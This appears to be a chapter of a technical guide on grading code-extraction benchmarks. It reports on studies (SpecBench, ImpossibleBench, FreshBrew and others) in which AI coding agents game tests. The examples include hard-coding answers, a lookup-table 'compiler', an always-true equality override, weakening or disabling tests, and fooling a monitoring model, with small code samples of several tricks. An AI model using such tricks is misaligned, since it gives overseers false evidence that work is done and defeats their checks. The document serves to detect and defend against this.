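Neither check detects a monkey-patched function inside a genuine library. The grader can look for one by recording which library functions the original test calls and checking whether the extracted file calls them too. If the original called `json.loads` and the extracted file never does, something may have replaced it. The recorder needs Python's `sys.setprofile` because, unlike `sys.settrace`, it reports calls to functions written in C.

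A call can be missing for legitimate reasons. The model may have correctly deleted a call whose result was never used, or the library may have saved an earlier result. Packages also call other libraries while they load, and an extracted file often doesn't need those calls. If the original test mocks a library, neither version should reach the real one. A call that does reach the library doesn't prove the code is faithful either, because the code could call the real function, ignore its result and return a hard-coded 20.

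## Hard-coded outputs

A hard-coded output goes further than a stub because the model writes the final answer into the code, as a constant or lookup table, instead of the computation that should produce it. The simplest case is the shop file whose `gross` function contains only `return 60.0`.

### Constants that are not hard-coded outputs

Most programs contain constants, and most constants are harmless. The program needs the 20 in the shop's `RATES` to work out British prices, and that number stays the same whatever the customer buys. The 60.0 is correct for a net price of 50 but wrong for almost any other. It belongs in the test, which has to state the expected answer, but not in `gross`.

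A lookup table can be a genuine part of a program, as `RATES` is when it maps each country to its tax rate. A memorised table instead maps the test's inputs to their answers. Telling the two apart may take judgement when someone writes a program from scratch. It is easier in extraction because the result can be compared with the original code, and the model should copy any table the original contains.

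Constant folding means computing a fixed expression in advance, for example replacing `60 * 60 * 24` with `86400`. Python does this when it compiles a program, without changing the source text. The result doesn't depend on any input, so folding it doesn't hard-code an output. A model that made the same change in an extracted file would still break Gistify's rule against rewording lines.

Programmers also use "hard-coding" more loosely, for any fixed value where a general solution would be better. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*. They examined 243 failed attempts by three models to resolve issues in Python projects, and put nine, three per model, under "Hardcoding / Bad Practices". In one, GPT-5 wrote a Linux folder path into pylint, where the developers' own fix uses a library to find the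 right folder on each operating system. GPT-5 made a poor assumption about users' computers, but it did not copy an answer from a test.

### Specialising code to one command

The difficult boundary is with specialisation, which means adapting a program to inputs known in advance. Gistify asks for specialised code. The extracted file has to serve only one command, and the faithful `gross` works only with rounding switched on. A model could go further and work out everything that depends on the known inputs:

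| What `gross` returns | What it assumes | `gross(80, "uk")` | `gross(10, "de")` |
|---|---|---|---|
| the computed price, rounded | rounding is on | 96.0 | 11.9 |
| `round(net * 1.2, 2)` | rounding is on and the country is Britain | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| `60.0` | all of that, and the net price is 50 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Each version is correct for the inputs that fit its assumptions. Tools called partial evaluators simplify programs this way automatically, usually to make them faster. The shop's test fixes every input, so a partial evaluator would reduce the program to `return 60.0`. If the only aim were to write the smallest program that works for the command, the hard-coded file would be the best answer.

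To avoid this result, Gistify allows a model to delete lines that the command doesn't run, but not to replace an expression with its value. Only the first version in the table follows this rule.

### The scores of a hard-coded file

None of Gistify's three measures exposes the hard-coded file:

| File | Execution fidelity | Line execution | Line existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful extracted file | 1 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
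| `gross` only returns 60.0 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| `gross` computes the price, then returns 60.0 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Best average among the tested models | 0.61 | 83.1% | 69.6% |

The best execution fidelity and line existence come from Claude Sonnet 4 with GitHub Copilot, and the best line execution from GPT-5 with mini-SWE-agent. The file that only returns 60.0 beats all three averages. The third file is harder to spot:

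```python
RATES = {"uk": 20, "de": 19}

def rate(country):
    return RATES[country]

def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    if rounding:
        return 60.0

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

The code looks up the tax rate and calculates the price, but never uses the calculated price. Only one line is new, so the existence rate is 89 per cent. In a file of 100 lines, one such line would leave the rate at 99 per cent. A grader looking for hard-coded outputs therefore has to read the lines that have no match in the original, because the existence rate can be high even when an output is hard-coded.

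In their prompt, Lee and colleagues forbid hard-coded outputs, but they don't report how many files contained them. Their grader runs the original test with its original values, so the file above would get full marks for execution fidelity.

### Held-out inputs that follow the same path

A held-out input is one that the model never saw. For the shop, a grader could call `gross(80, "uk")` and compare the result with the original's. Nobody has to write down the expected answer, because running the original supplies it. The choice of input matters, however:

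| Call | Original | Faithful file | File that returns 60.0 | New line run in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gross(80, "uk")` | 96.0 | 96.0 | 60.0 | none |
| `gross(0.333, "uk")` | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60.0 | none |
| `gross(0.333, "uk", rounding=False)` | about 0.3996 | `None` | 60.0 | `return value` |

The first two calls distinguish the faithful file from the hard-coded one. Both files fail the third call because, when rounding is turned off, the original runs `return value`, a line the model correctly deleted.

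Held-out inputs must therefore follow the same path as the original run. In practice, a grader can find them like this:

1. Run the entry command on the original with a tracer, and record the lines that run.
2. Change a value in the test, such as the net price.
3. Run the original again. If it reaches any line that is not in the record, discard the input.
4. Otherwise, give the same input to the extracted file and compare the results.

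The new run may skip some of the recorded lines, since a faithful file still contains the ones it needs. The held-out input must run no new lines, and it must also not depend on data that the original run set but never used. Suppose `rates.py` also had a separate line, `RATES["ie"] = 23`. Python would run it when the module loads, but the British test doesn't use it, so a model could reasonably delete it. An Irish price would then run no new line in the original but would still crash the extracted file.

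The safest choice is to change plain numbers and leave names and keys alone, but this can miss code such as `round(net * 1.2, 2)`, which gives the right answer for ordinary British prices. Testing a German price exposes the error, and the test is fair in this case because both tax rates are on one line.

Some tests have no second input to try. If a test only checks that a library reports its version as 2.1, the grader has to compare the code with the original. Held-out tests can also miss a shortcut. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, in which language model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

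### Checks that need no new input

One way to find a hard-coded output is to search the code for the test's answers. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, describes a simple version in which a program lists the numbers and strings in the new code that also appear in the tests. A person then judges each match, because values such as 0, an empty string or a standard error message are usually harmless, while an exact expected output is not.

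Outside the test itself, the only match in the hard-coded shop file is 60.0. The faithful file also has a match, `"uk"`, but a grader for extraction can ignore it because that string is in the original `RATES`. The search misses hard-coded answers that share no value with the test, such as `return net + 10`, which gives 60 for a net price of 50.

*TestJack* lists a related pattern, input special-casing, in which `if` statements check for the exact inputs that the tests use. For example, a version of `gross` might return 60.0 for a net price of 50 in Britain and calculate every other price. If the calculation were correct, no held-out price would reveal the special case, because 60.0 is the right answer for that input. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, classes both patterns as "visible-test overfitting", separate from tampering with the tests.

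Another check is to break part of the program on purpose and rerun the tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. When the agents could run the 222 tests, some put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the library unused or missing. The researchers then disabled parts of the libraries. All 29 tests for resizing columns still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude Opus 4.7 run whose page used its library.

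The agents had not hard-coded anything here, since the page could resize columns properly. The work was in the wrong place, which a held-out input would not have shown. The same method exposes the disguised shop file. With `rate` changed to return 0, the original and the faithful file both give 50.0 and fail the test, while the disguised file still gives 60.0 and passes. Making the same change in the original is important because a weak test may pass there too, as the shop's test does when the rounding step is removed.

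### Files written for one parameter

The shop's test could check two prices by running the same function with two sets of values, called parameters:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("net, country, expected", [
    (50, "uk", 60.0),
    (10, "de", 11.9),
])
def test_gross(net, country, expected):
    assert gross(net, country) == expected
```

A command can run both cases, or it can name just one by including that case's values in square brackets, as in `test_gross[50-uk-60.0]`. Lee and colleagues found that when the command named one case, models often wrote a file for that case alone.

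Two examples come from the requests library. One test checks how a function splits a content-type header, the label that tells a browser what kind of file it is receiving. The original test has a list of headers with their expected results. The model removed the list and wrote the single header from the command, with its expected result, into the body of the test. In the other example, the model deleted the list of web addresses but left `url` and `expected` as arguments of the function, so pytest would have had no values for them.

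Part of this behaviour follows the prompt, because the model should delete any line that runs only for the other headers. But the model may change only the test's imports, so rewriting the test is a violation. Lee and colleagues print only the test functions, so the examples don't show whether the models also tailored the functions under test.

To avoid the problem, Lee and colleagues combined all the cases of a test into one task, and the grader runs every case. The extracted file then has to keep each line that any of the cases needs, and `return 60.0` fails on the German price. But the model can read all the values in the test, so a table would still pass:

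```python
def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    return {(50, "uk"): 60.0, (10, "de"): 11.9}[net, country]
```

### SpecBench

The clearest example of a memorised table comes from SpecBench, where agents write large programs from a specification. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which averages 59 tests and checks features one at a time. The held-out set averages 93 tests and combines the same features, as ordinary use would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test may need both in one query.

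Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on held-out tests from the pass rate on visible tests and call the difference the reward hacking gap. Every model they tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and tended to be larger for longer programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with solutions over 25,000 lines.

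The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length is only a rough predictor, since it accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was given the task of writing a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matched a fingerprint of each test program to its saved output. Codex's compiler calculated the fingerprint of its input, looked up the saved output and produced code that printed it. It could not compile any other program. A search for literals shared with the tests might well have missed the table, because the table contained fingerprints and raw bytes rather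 than the original text.

Codex had already written a real compiler earlier in the same run. An outer program called AIDE was choosing between versions by their visible test scores, and it selected the table. These are the scores of both versions and of two other programs:

| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Held-out tests passed (%) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a table | 97 | 0 | memorised answers |
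| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53 | 43 | incomplete |
| SQL database | 100 | 35 | features don't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | accepts invalid programs |

The database had separate code for each kind of query and no shared record of the columns, so grouping failed after a join. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision in a separate project that did not use SpecBench. The compiler handles most valid programs correctly but also accepts faulty ones, such as a program with a `break` outside any loop. Neither the database nor the compiler contains memorised answers, so "reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for much of what SpecBench measures. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing in combination were much more common.

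They also tried showing the agents more tests, including some that combined features. The database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's rose by 25, and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so each test accounts for about nine points.

SpecBench's held-out tests would not suit extraction. They deliberately run new code paths, which is fair when the task is to write a whole database. A faithful extracted file would fail them because it lacks the code for those paths.

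### AgentSWE

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing a database. In the ten tasks that start from scratch, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work up to ten times and receives a score and comments on the examples. A language model then grades the finished agent on six held-out cases, using criteria taken from the requirement. Programs that crash, run out of time or produce no readable output get zero.

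Five models each attempted the ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. Eleven runs had a final score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

Only one of the eleven had hard-coded its examples, although a drop that large looks like memorising. Qwen3.6, a small model with downloadable weights, had written a 2,073-line script for analysing databases. The script searched for phrases from the two example requests, such as "recognized net sales", and ran database queries prepared for the matching request, with the dates already filled in. Its results page also switched between two ready-made panels. The panels were hard-coded outputs in the strict sense, but most of the script was input special-casing, because the queries did read the data.

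The script scored 96 on the examples at the end, but on five of the six held-out cases it stopped after 0.01 seconds with the message "Unknown case type: None". On the sixth, it looked for a table that did not exist. Comments on its last submission had already pointed out the ready-made panels.

Crashes were far more common than memorising. Across all 50 runs, Wang and colleagues have execution records for 270 attempts at held-out cases. Of these, 139 ended with an error, 15 ran out of time and three failed for other reasons. Some errors came from code that could not read a new input, and others from agents that checked their own output and rejected it. A program can also fail because the new case is too hard. In a separate experiment with a longer time limit, an agent for proving theorems scored 100 on its examples but completed only one of six held-out proofs.

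In ordinary overfitting, which lies between memorising the examples and failing honestly, the program does real work, but its design suits the examples better than the general task. In another group of tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of 25 such runs. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave each visible category its own instructions. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 points on the held-out ones.

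Picking the best of several versions can produce a gap between visible and held-out results even when no model has fitted its code to the examples. In 19 of those 25 runs, the chosen version tied with the runner-up or beat it by one solved case. Some of the chosen versions were probably just lucky on the visible cases, which doesn't help on new ones. Across the 25 runs, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones.

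A low held-out score therefore doesn't prove that a model hard-coded anything. Someone has to read the code, or at least the error messages, to find out why the program failed.

### How often models hard-code outputs

Hard-coding may be very rare when the model can solve the problem. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), Wu, Anderson and Guha gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages, 2,000 sessions in all. The agents could see every test and were told in the prompt that only these tests mattered. The researchers found cheating in only two sessions.

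Contest problems have short solutions, and the models usually found them. The reference solution for SpecBench's C compiler has about 50,000 lines, and writing a table was much easier than writing a compiler that passed as many tests. The difficulty of writing a real solution may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and prompts, and only SpecBench had an outer program that chose between versions by their visible scores.

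## Changed and replaced tests

Instead of hard-coding the answer a test expects, a model can change the test so that its program passes. Gistify lets a model change only the test's imports, so almost any other edit to the test breaks a rule. In other work, changing a test can be legitimate. For example, moving a project to a newer version of its language may require rewriting tests that relied on the old version.

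### Four kinds of change

The shop's test has one import and one assertion, `assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0`. A model could change it in four ways:

| Kind of change | Example | What the test still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary edit | delete `from shop.price import gross` | a price of 60.0 |
| Change of form | move the assertion out of `test_gross` into a script | a price of 60.0, but pytest finds no test |
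| Weakened assertion | `assert gross(50, "uk") > 0` | any positive price |
| Deletion | remove `test_gross` | nothing |

The import has to be removed because `gross` is now in the same file as the test. Changing a test's form can break the entry command even when the assertions stay the same. Lee and colleagues show an example from the requests library. The original test function had a list of two inputs with their expected results, and pytest ran the function once for each. The model replaced it with two bare `assert` statements that check the same inputs and results, so the function named in the entry command no longer exists.

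A weakened assertion is harder to notice, because the test keeps its name, runs the same code and passes. Cutting a list of test cases down to one also weakens a test. In MockBench, Claude Code weakened a test that checked for one call by changing the check to "at least once".

### Mutation testing

Suppose a model copying the shop's tax table writes 19 for Britain instead of 20. The price becomes 59.5. The original test fails, but a test that only requires a positive price still passes.

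Mutation testing turns this idea into a measurement of how much a test can catch:

1. Run the test on the correct program to confirm that it passes.
2. Plant one small fault in the program. Programmers call the faulty version a mutant.
3. Run the test again. If it fails, it has caught the fault.
4. Undo the fault, plant another and repeat. The share of faults caught is the mutation score.

Five faults in the shop give these results:

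| Planted fault | Price | `== 60.0` | `> 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"uk": 20` becomes `"uk": 19` | 59.5 | fails | passes |
| `100 + rate(country)` becomes `100 - rate(country)` | 40.0 | fails | passes |
| `net * (...)` becomes `net / (...)` | 0.0 | fails | fails |
| `round(value, 2)` becomes `value` | 60.0 | passes | passes |
| `"de": 19` becomes `"de": 18` | 60.0 | passes | passes |

The original test catches three of the five faults, and the weakened test catches one. A grader can check whether a model has weakened a test by looking for faults that the old version catches and the new one misses. This works even if the model has rewritten every line of the test, in which case comparing the two texts would reveal little.

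Both tests miss two of the faults, so those gaps were already in the original test. One of these faults removes the rounding, so a deletion loop can cut that step out of the shop code and still pass.

Some mutants behave exactly like the correct program. If someone deletes the shop's check for unknown countries, the lookup in `RATES` raises the same `KeyError`, so no test could catch the change. A good test suite may therefore score below 100 per cent. The method is also slow on large projects, because the tests have to run again for every fault.

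### How models changed Gistify's tests

Lee and colleagues found that models commonly modified tests in three ways. The models moved the test's contents into a block that runs only when someone starts the file as a script, added such a block when the test was already in place, or built a fake package in memory to get the test to run.

The unnecessary block does the least harm. In one file extracted from pylint, the model copied the test class and added three lines that create an instance of the class and call its test. A comment describes them as the "main execution for pytest", although pytest never runs them. The file still works, but the new lines break the rule against adding code.

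Moving the test's contents does much more harm, and missing test functions made up 77.9 per cent of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be familiar with projects that have such script blocks. If so, many of these failures come from that familiarity rather than from an attempt to avoid the test.

A model can also invent a test. In the failed pylint file with the "minimal version" of `discover_package_path`, the model kept the original test's name but replaced most of its content. The original test creates a temporary project and checks which folder the function finds. The model's version used a folder of test data and checked Python's module search path.

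### The Test F1 score

Lee and colleagues measure these changes with Test F1, which compares the lines of the original test with the lines of the test in the extracted file:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of the new test's lines that are in the original, and recall is the share of the original's lines that are in the new test. The shop's test function has two lines. If a model weakens the assertion, only the other line still matches, so precision and recall are both 50 per cent, and so is the score.

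The score measures copying, so it doesn't show whether a test has been weakened. Writing `assert 60.0 == gross(50, "uk")` leaves the check the same but also scores 50 per cent. In a test of 20 lines, weakening the only assertion would leave the score at 95 per cent.

In SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average at 60.0, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 55.9, GPT-5-mini at 47.9 and GPT-5 at 45.0. Even Claude Sonnet 4 therefore changed or left out a large part of the tests it was told to copy.

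### Does copying the test lead to success?

Test F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with execution fidelity. Lee and colleagues think this is because models work backwards from the test, so a model that fails to find or copy the test gets everything that follows wrong.

The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, since a file with no test function gets a Test F1 of zero and also counts as a failure. A short, simple test is probably easier to copy, and the code behind it may be easier to extract. The cause could also run the other way, if a model that can't get the code to work changes the test to fit the code it has.

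The reported p-value of 0.01 is far larger than a correlation of 0.76 across 150 separate tests would give. It fits about ten data points, so the correlation may be between averages of groups of tests. Averages often correlate more strongly than individual results.

An experiment is better evidence. Lee and colleagues put the correct test function into the prompt, so that Claude Sonnet 4 no longer had to find it. They used the same 50 pylint tests as in their other experiments on giving the model help:

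| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Test supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Test F1 | 68.4 | 85.3 |
| Execution fidelity | 42.0% | 60.0% |

Success rose by nine tests out of 50 when the researchers changed one thing, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of copying the test from the effect of knowing its contents. A model with the test in its prompt needs several fewer search steps and immediately sees which functions the test calls. Either advantage could raise the success rate even if the model copied the test no more carefully.

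Adding missing test functions to finished files, by contrast, usually didn't make them pass. Together, the two results suggest that seeing the test early helps a model choose the right code, and that having the test in the finished file matters less. This conclusion is tentative because the missing functions came mostly from the GPT-5 models, while the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed 40 per cent of the tests after receiving the test function, so handling the test well isn't enough to pass.

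### Restoring the original test

The usual remedy for a changed test is to put the original back before grading. Gistify does this, which makes it puzzling that a missing test can still be a failure. The explanation is the order of the steps:

1. The grader checks whether the extracted file contains the test function that the command names. If it doesn't, the attempt fails and pytest never runs.
2. If the function is there, the grader replaces it with the original.
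3. The grader runs the command and compares the result with the original run.

Restoring therefore only replaces an existing test and does not supply a missing one. A model that weakens the assertion is not penalized if its code is right, while a model that moves the assertion unchanged into a script fails. This is reasonable for measuring execution fidelity, because the command has to find a test with the right name. But the measure is a poor guide to which models respect the test. To find that out, a grader has to compare the model's test with the original before replacing it.

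The grader also has to restore everything the test depends on. Suppose the shop's test kept its expected price outside the function:

```python
EXPECTED = 60.0

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == EXPECTED
```

A model that had copied the tax rate as 19 could change `EXPECTED` to 59.5 to match. If the grader replaced only `test_gross`, the file would still pass. A model could also change helper functions or the setup code that pytest runs before a test, with the same result.

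### ImpossibleBench

When a model changes a test, it can be hard to tell whether it misunderstood the task or changed the test just to pass it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes this easier to judge by giving models tests that no correct program can pass. It adapts mutation testing by putting faults in the tests instead of the program.

Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong. In the shop example, the test would require 61.0, although the specification's 20 per cent tax gives 60.0. In the conflicting version, the wrong assertion stands beside the correct one, so the test requires both 60.0 and 61.0. In the prompt, they instruct the model to follow the specification, to stop if the tests contradict it, and not to modify the tests. The model can therefore pass only by breaking an instruction, and they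 call the pass rate the cheating rate.

The tasks are 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes in real Python projects from SWE-bench, both existing benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the faulty tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each faulty test on the correct fix and on the unchanged program, and discarded the test if either version passed it.

These are the cheating rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks:

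| Model | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 |
| o3 | 39 |

GPT-5 cheated on three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9 per cent) and on 54 per cent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The conflicting tasks give stronger evidence of a deliberate workaround, because a model might mistake a single wrong value for a real requirement, but no ordinary function can return both 60.0 and 61.0 for the same input.

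Zhong and colleagues found four ways of passing. Models changed the test, wrote special cases for its inputs, counted calls so that a repeated question got a different answer, or redefined what "equal" means. GPT-5 did the last of these in Django, a library for building websites, with an error code that counted as equal to any string. The same trick in the shop would look like this:

```python
class Price(float):
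    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If `gross` returns a `Price`, the assertion passes whatever the number is. Restoring the original test doesn't prevent this. The grader would have to convert the result to a plain number before comparing it.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the test in more than 79 per cent of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14 per cent of the time. Restoring the original tests is therefore a good defence against Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but a weak one against GPT-5 and o3.

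"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these edits. In one scikit-learn task, the faulty test required two references to the same class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why the original could not be right. The model was correct about Python, and its edit probably restored the true test. But it had been told to leave the tests alone and report the problem, so the pass counts as cheating.

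### What lowered the cheating rate

Prompt wording made a large difference on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent with a looser prompt to 1 per cent with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. All the prompts banned changes to the tests, but only the strictest told the model to stop if it found a contradiction. Wording had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66 per cent with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one.

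Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. This lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from a set-up that kept asking for another attempt. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

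Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. With read-only tests, the models did as well on ordinary tasks as with full access. They could no longer gain by editing the tests, but they could still use special cases or redefine equality.

As monitors reading the transcripts of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent of the passes and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. In one task, the specification required the model to stop using an outdated database setting, but the faulty test passed only if that setting took priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

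Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. In SpecBench, the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the program. Both results can hold, because a model can take a shortcut when a task is hard and can also force tests to pass more easily in code it handles well.

The method would also suit Gistify, because a faithful extracted file must fail any test that the original fails. A grader could put a wrong price in the shop's test before the model starts. If the model's file passed, the model would have changed the test or the program.

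### Results for newer models

The ImpossibleBench figures are for models from 2025, and newer models have mostly been evaluated with other tests. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, or 20.0 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 and 37.5 per cent respectively.

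*CheatBench* (2026) covers ten kinds of work, including software engineering, and found that current leading models still cheat often. Its software engineering score counts a task as cheating if the model cheated in any recorded attempt, so it will be higher than the rate of cheating per attempt.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own evaluation, and thinks that how developers train a model matters more. The two evaluations covered different behaviors, and AISI's included searching the internet for answers and attacking the wrong computer.

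A model may also take advantage of a test that someone else has switched off. *why do models task game*, a 2026 study, asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to speed up a program that draws charts without changing the charts. The project's automatic checks normally covered both requirements, but the instructions said that the check on the charts was temporarily disabled. In 2 of 77 runs, the model noticed this, met the speed target by changing the charts, and marked the work as ready. In one of those runs, only 7.7 per cent of the output still matched the original.

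### Java migration and lost tests

Restoring the original tests works only if they can still run. Programs written for Java 8, released in 2014, often need changes to work on Java 17, and sometimes their tests do too. One test in the native-lib-loader library relied on an internal detail of Java 8 that later versions dropped, so it fails on Java 17 even if the library works correctly.

May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, tested agents on 228 Java projects that work on version 8 but not on 17. A migration succeeds if it meets three conditions:

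- The project compiles on the new version.
- All the original tests pass without modification.
- Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

The coverage condition is meant to catch lost tests. If an agent deletes a test, or the code it tested, fewer lines run. May and colleagues set the limit after inspecting 50 migrations. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 per cent, and every drop above 5 per cent came from what they judged to be reward hacking. Many other cases of reward hacking lowered coverage by less than the limit, so the check misses them.

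| Model or tool | Compiles (%) | Tests pass (%) | Coverage also holds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 63.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| o3-mini | 52.2 | 36.9 | 27.8 |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

About one in six of Gemini's passing migrations and one in four of o3-mini's lost too much coverage. OpenRewrite, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules, migrated few projects, but none of those migrations failed the coverage check.

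Agents can disable a test without deleting it. In the DaisyDiff project, Gemini 2.5 Flash configured the build to exclude two failing tests. In native-lib-loader, GPT-4.1 added a condition that skipped the failing test on newer versions of Java.

May and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 should have adapted the native-lib-loader test to modern Java. But under their second condition, an adapted test would not count as an unmodified original. A project like this one cannot be migrated under a strict ban on changing tests, so a fair grader needs a way to approve necessary changes.

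Coverage can also drop without cheating. In another project, o3-mini updated the code and accepted a passing test run, even though an important component had failed to load during the test. The program only logged the error, and the drop in coverage revealed the fault. May and colleagues list this as reward hacking, although the model changed no test and may not have noticed the error.

### Counting tests

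In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) check that agents don't remove or disable tests when migrating Java projects. They collected 5,102 Java 8 projects and ran their agents on a harder selection of 300. A program checks that the test methods have the same names before and after the migration. The number of test cases that run must not fall either, because an agent could leave a test in its file but disable it in the build settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent met these and the other basic conditions on 71.67 per cent of the 300 projects.

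The two benchmarks' checks catch different changes:

| Change to a test | Names match? | Number run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | no | falls | usually falls |
| Switched off in the build settings | yes | falls | usually falls |
| Returns before it calls the program | yes | same | usually falls |
| Renamed, otherwise intact | no | same | same |
| Assertion weakened | yes | same | same |

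Losing a test may not lower coverage if other tests run the same lines, and in a large project it may lower coverage by much less than the 5-point limit. Comparing test names raises a false alarm when an agent renames a test for a good reason.

None of these checks catches a weakened assertion. The shop's test runs the same lines whether it requires a price of 60.0, accepts any price above zero, or has no assertion at all. Planting faults in the code would expose the change, but neither benchmark does this.

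The checks also depend on the quality of the original tests. May and colleagues accepted only projects whose tests ran at least half of the lines of code. The full MigrationBench collection has no such minimum, and half of its projects have no more than two test cases. Keeping every test in such a project is weak evidence that the rest of the code still works.

Translation into another language is even harder if the tests are also in the old language. Bun's port avoided this problem because the same tests ran on both versions. Otherwise someone has to translate the tests, and a model that translates both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in each. If it misread the shop's tax rate as 19, it could also write 59.5 into the new test as the expected value. Taking the expected values from a run of the original program prevents this. A grader can then plant the same fault in both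 versions, such as a wrong tax rate, and check that the translated test fails wherever the original does.

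## How a grader combines its checks

Held-out inputs expose a hard-coded price but miss a rewritten calculation that gives the right answers. The line existence rate catches the rewritten calculation but misses a deleted rounding step. A grader therefore needs several checks. The slowest is having a person or model read the code, and the grader can save time by leaving it until last.

### The procedure

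The grader first runs the entry command twice on the original repository. If the two results agree, it keeps the output and the execution trace. It then takes each extracted file through these steps:

1. Move the file to a clean environment that has Python and the outside libraries but not the original package. A leftover import from the package will then crash.
2. Compare the model's test with the original, record any differences, and put the original test back.
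3. Run the entry command and compare the result with the original's.
4. Calculate the line execution rate and the line existence rate from the file as the model submitted it, and keep the lists of lines that did not run or have no match.
5. Compare the structure of the code with the original's, using syntax trees.
6. Check where each loaded module came from.
7. Try held-out inputs that follow the same path through the original.
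8. Send doubtful cases to a model or a person.

The agent must have no way to alter the grader or the grader's copy of the original.

Lee and colleagues' protocol for Gistify covers roughly steps 2 to 4. A file that fails step 3 is not faithful, regardless of the results of later steps, but the grader can still inspect its text to see what went wrong.

In step 8, the grader should send the reviewer its evidence along with the file. If one line has no match, the reviewer needs that line, the original function and the results on the held-out inputs. The reviewer should also get a list of statements that ran in the original but are missing from the extracted file. For the faithful shop file, the list has four statements, and there is a simple explanation for why each is missing. There would be no simple explanation if `value = round(value, 2)` were missing.

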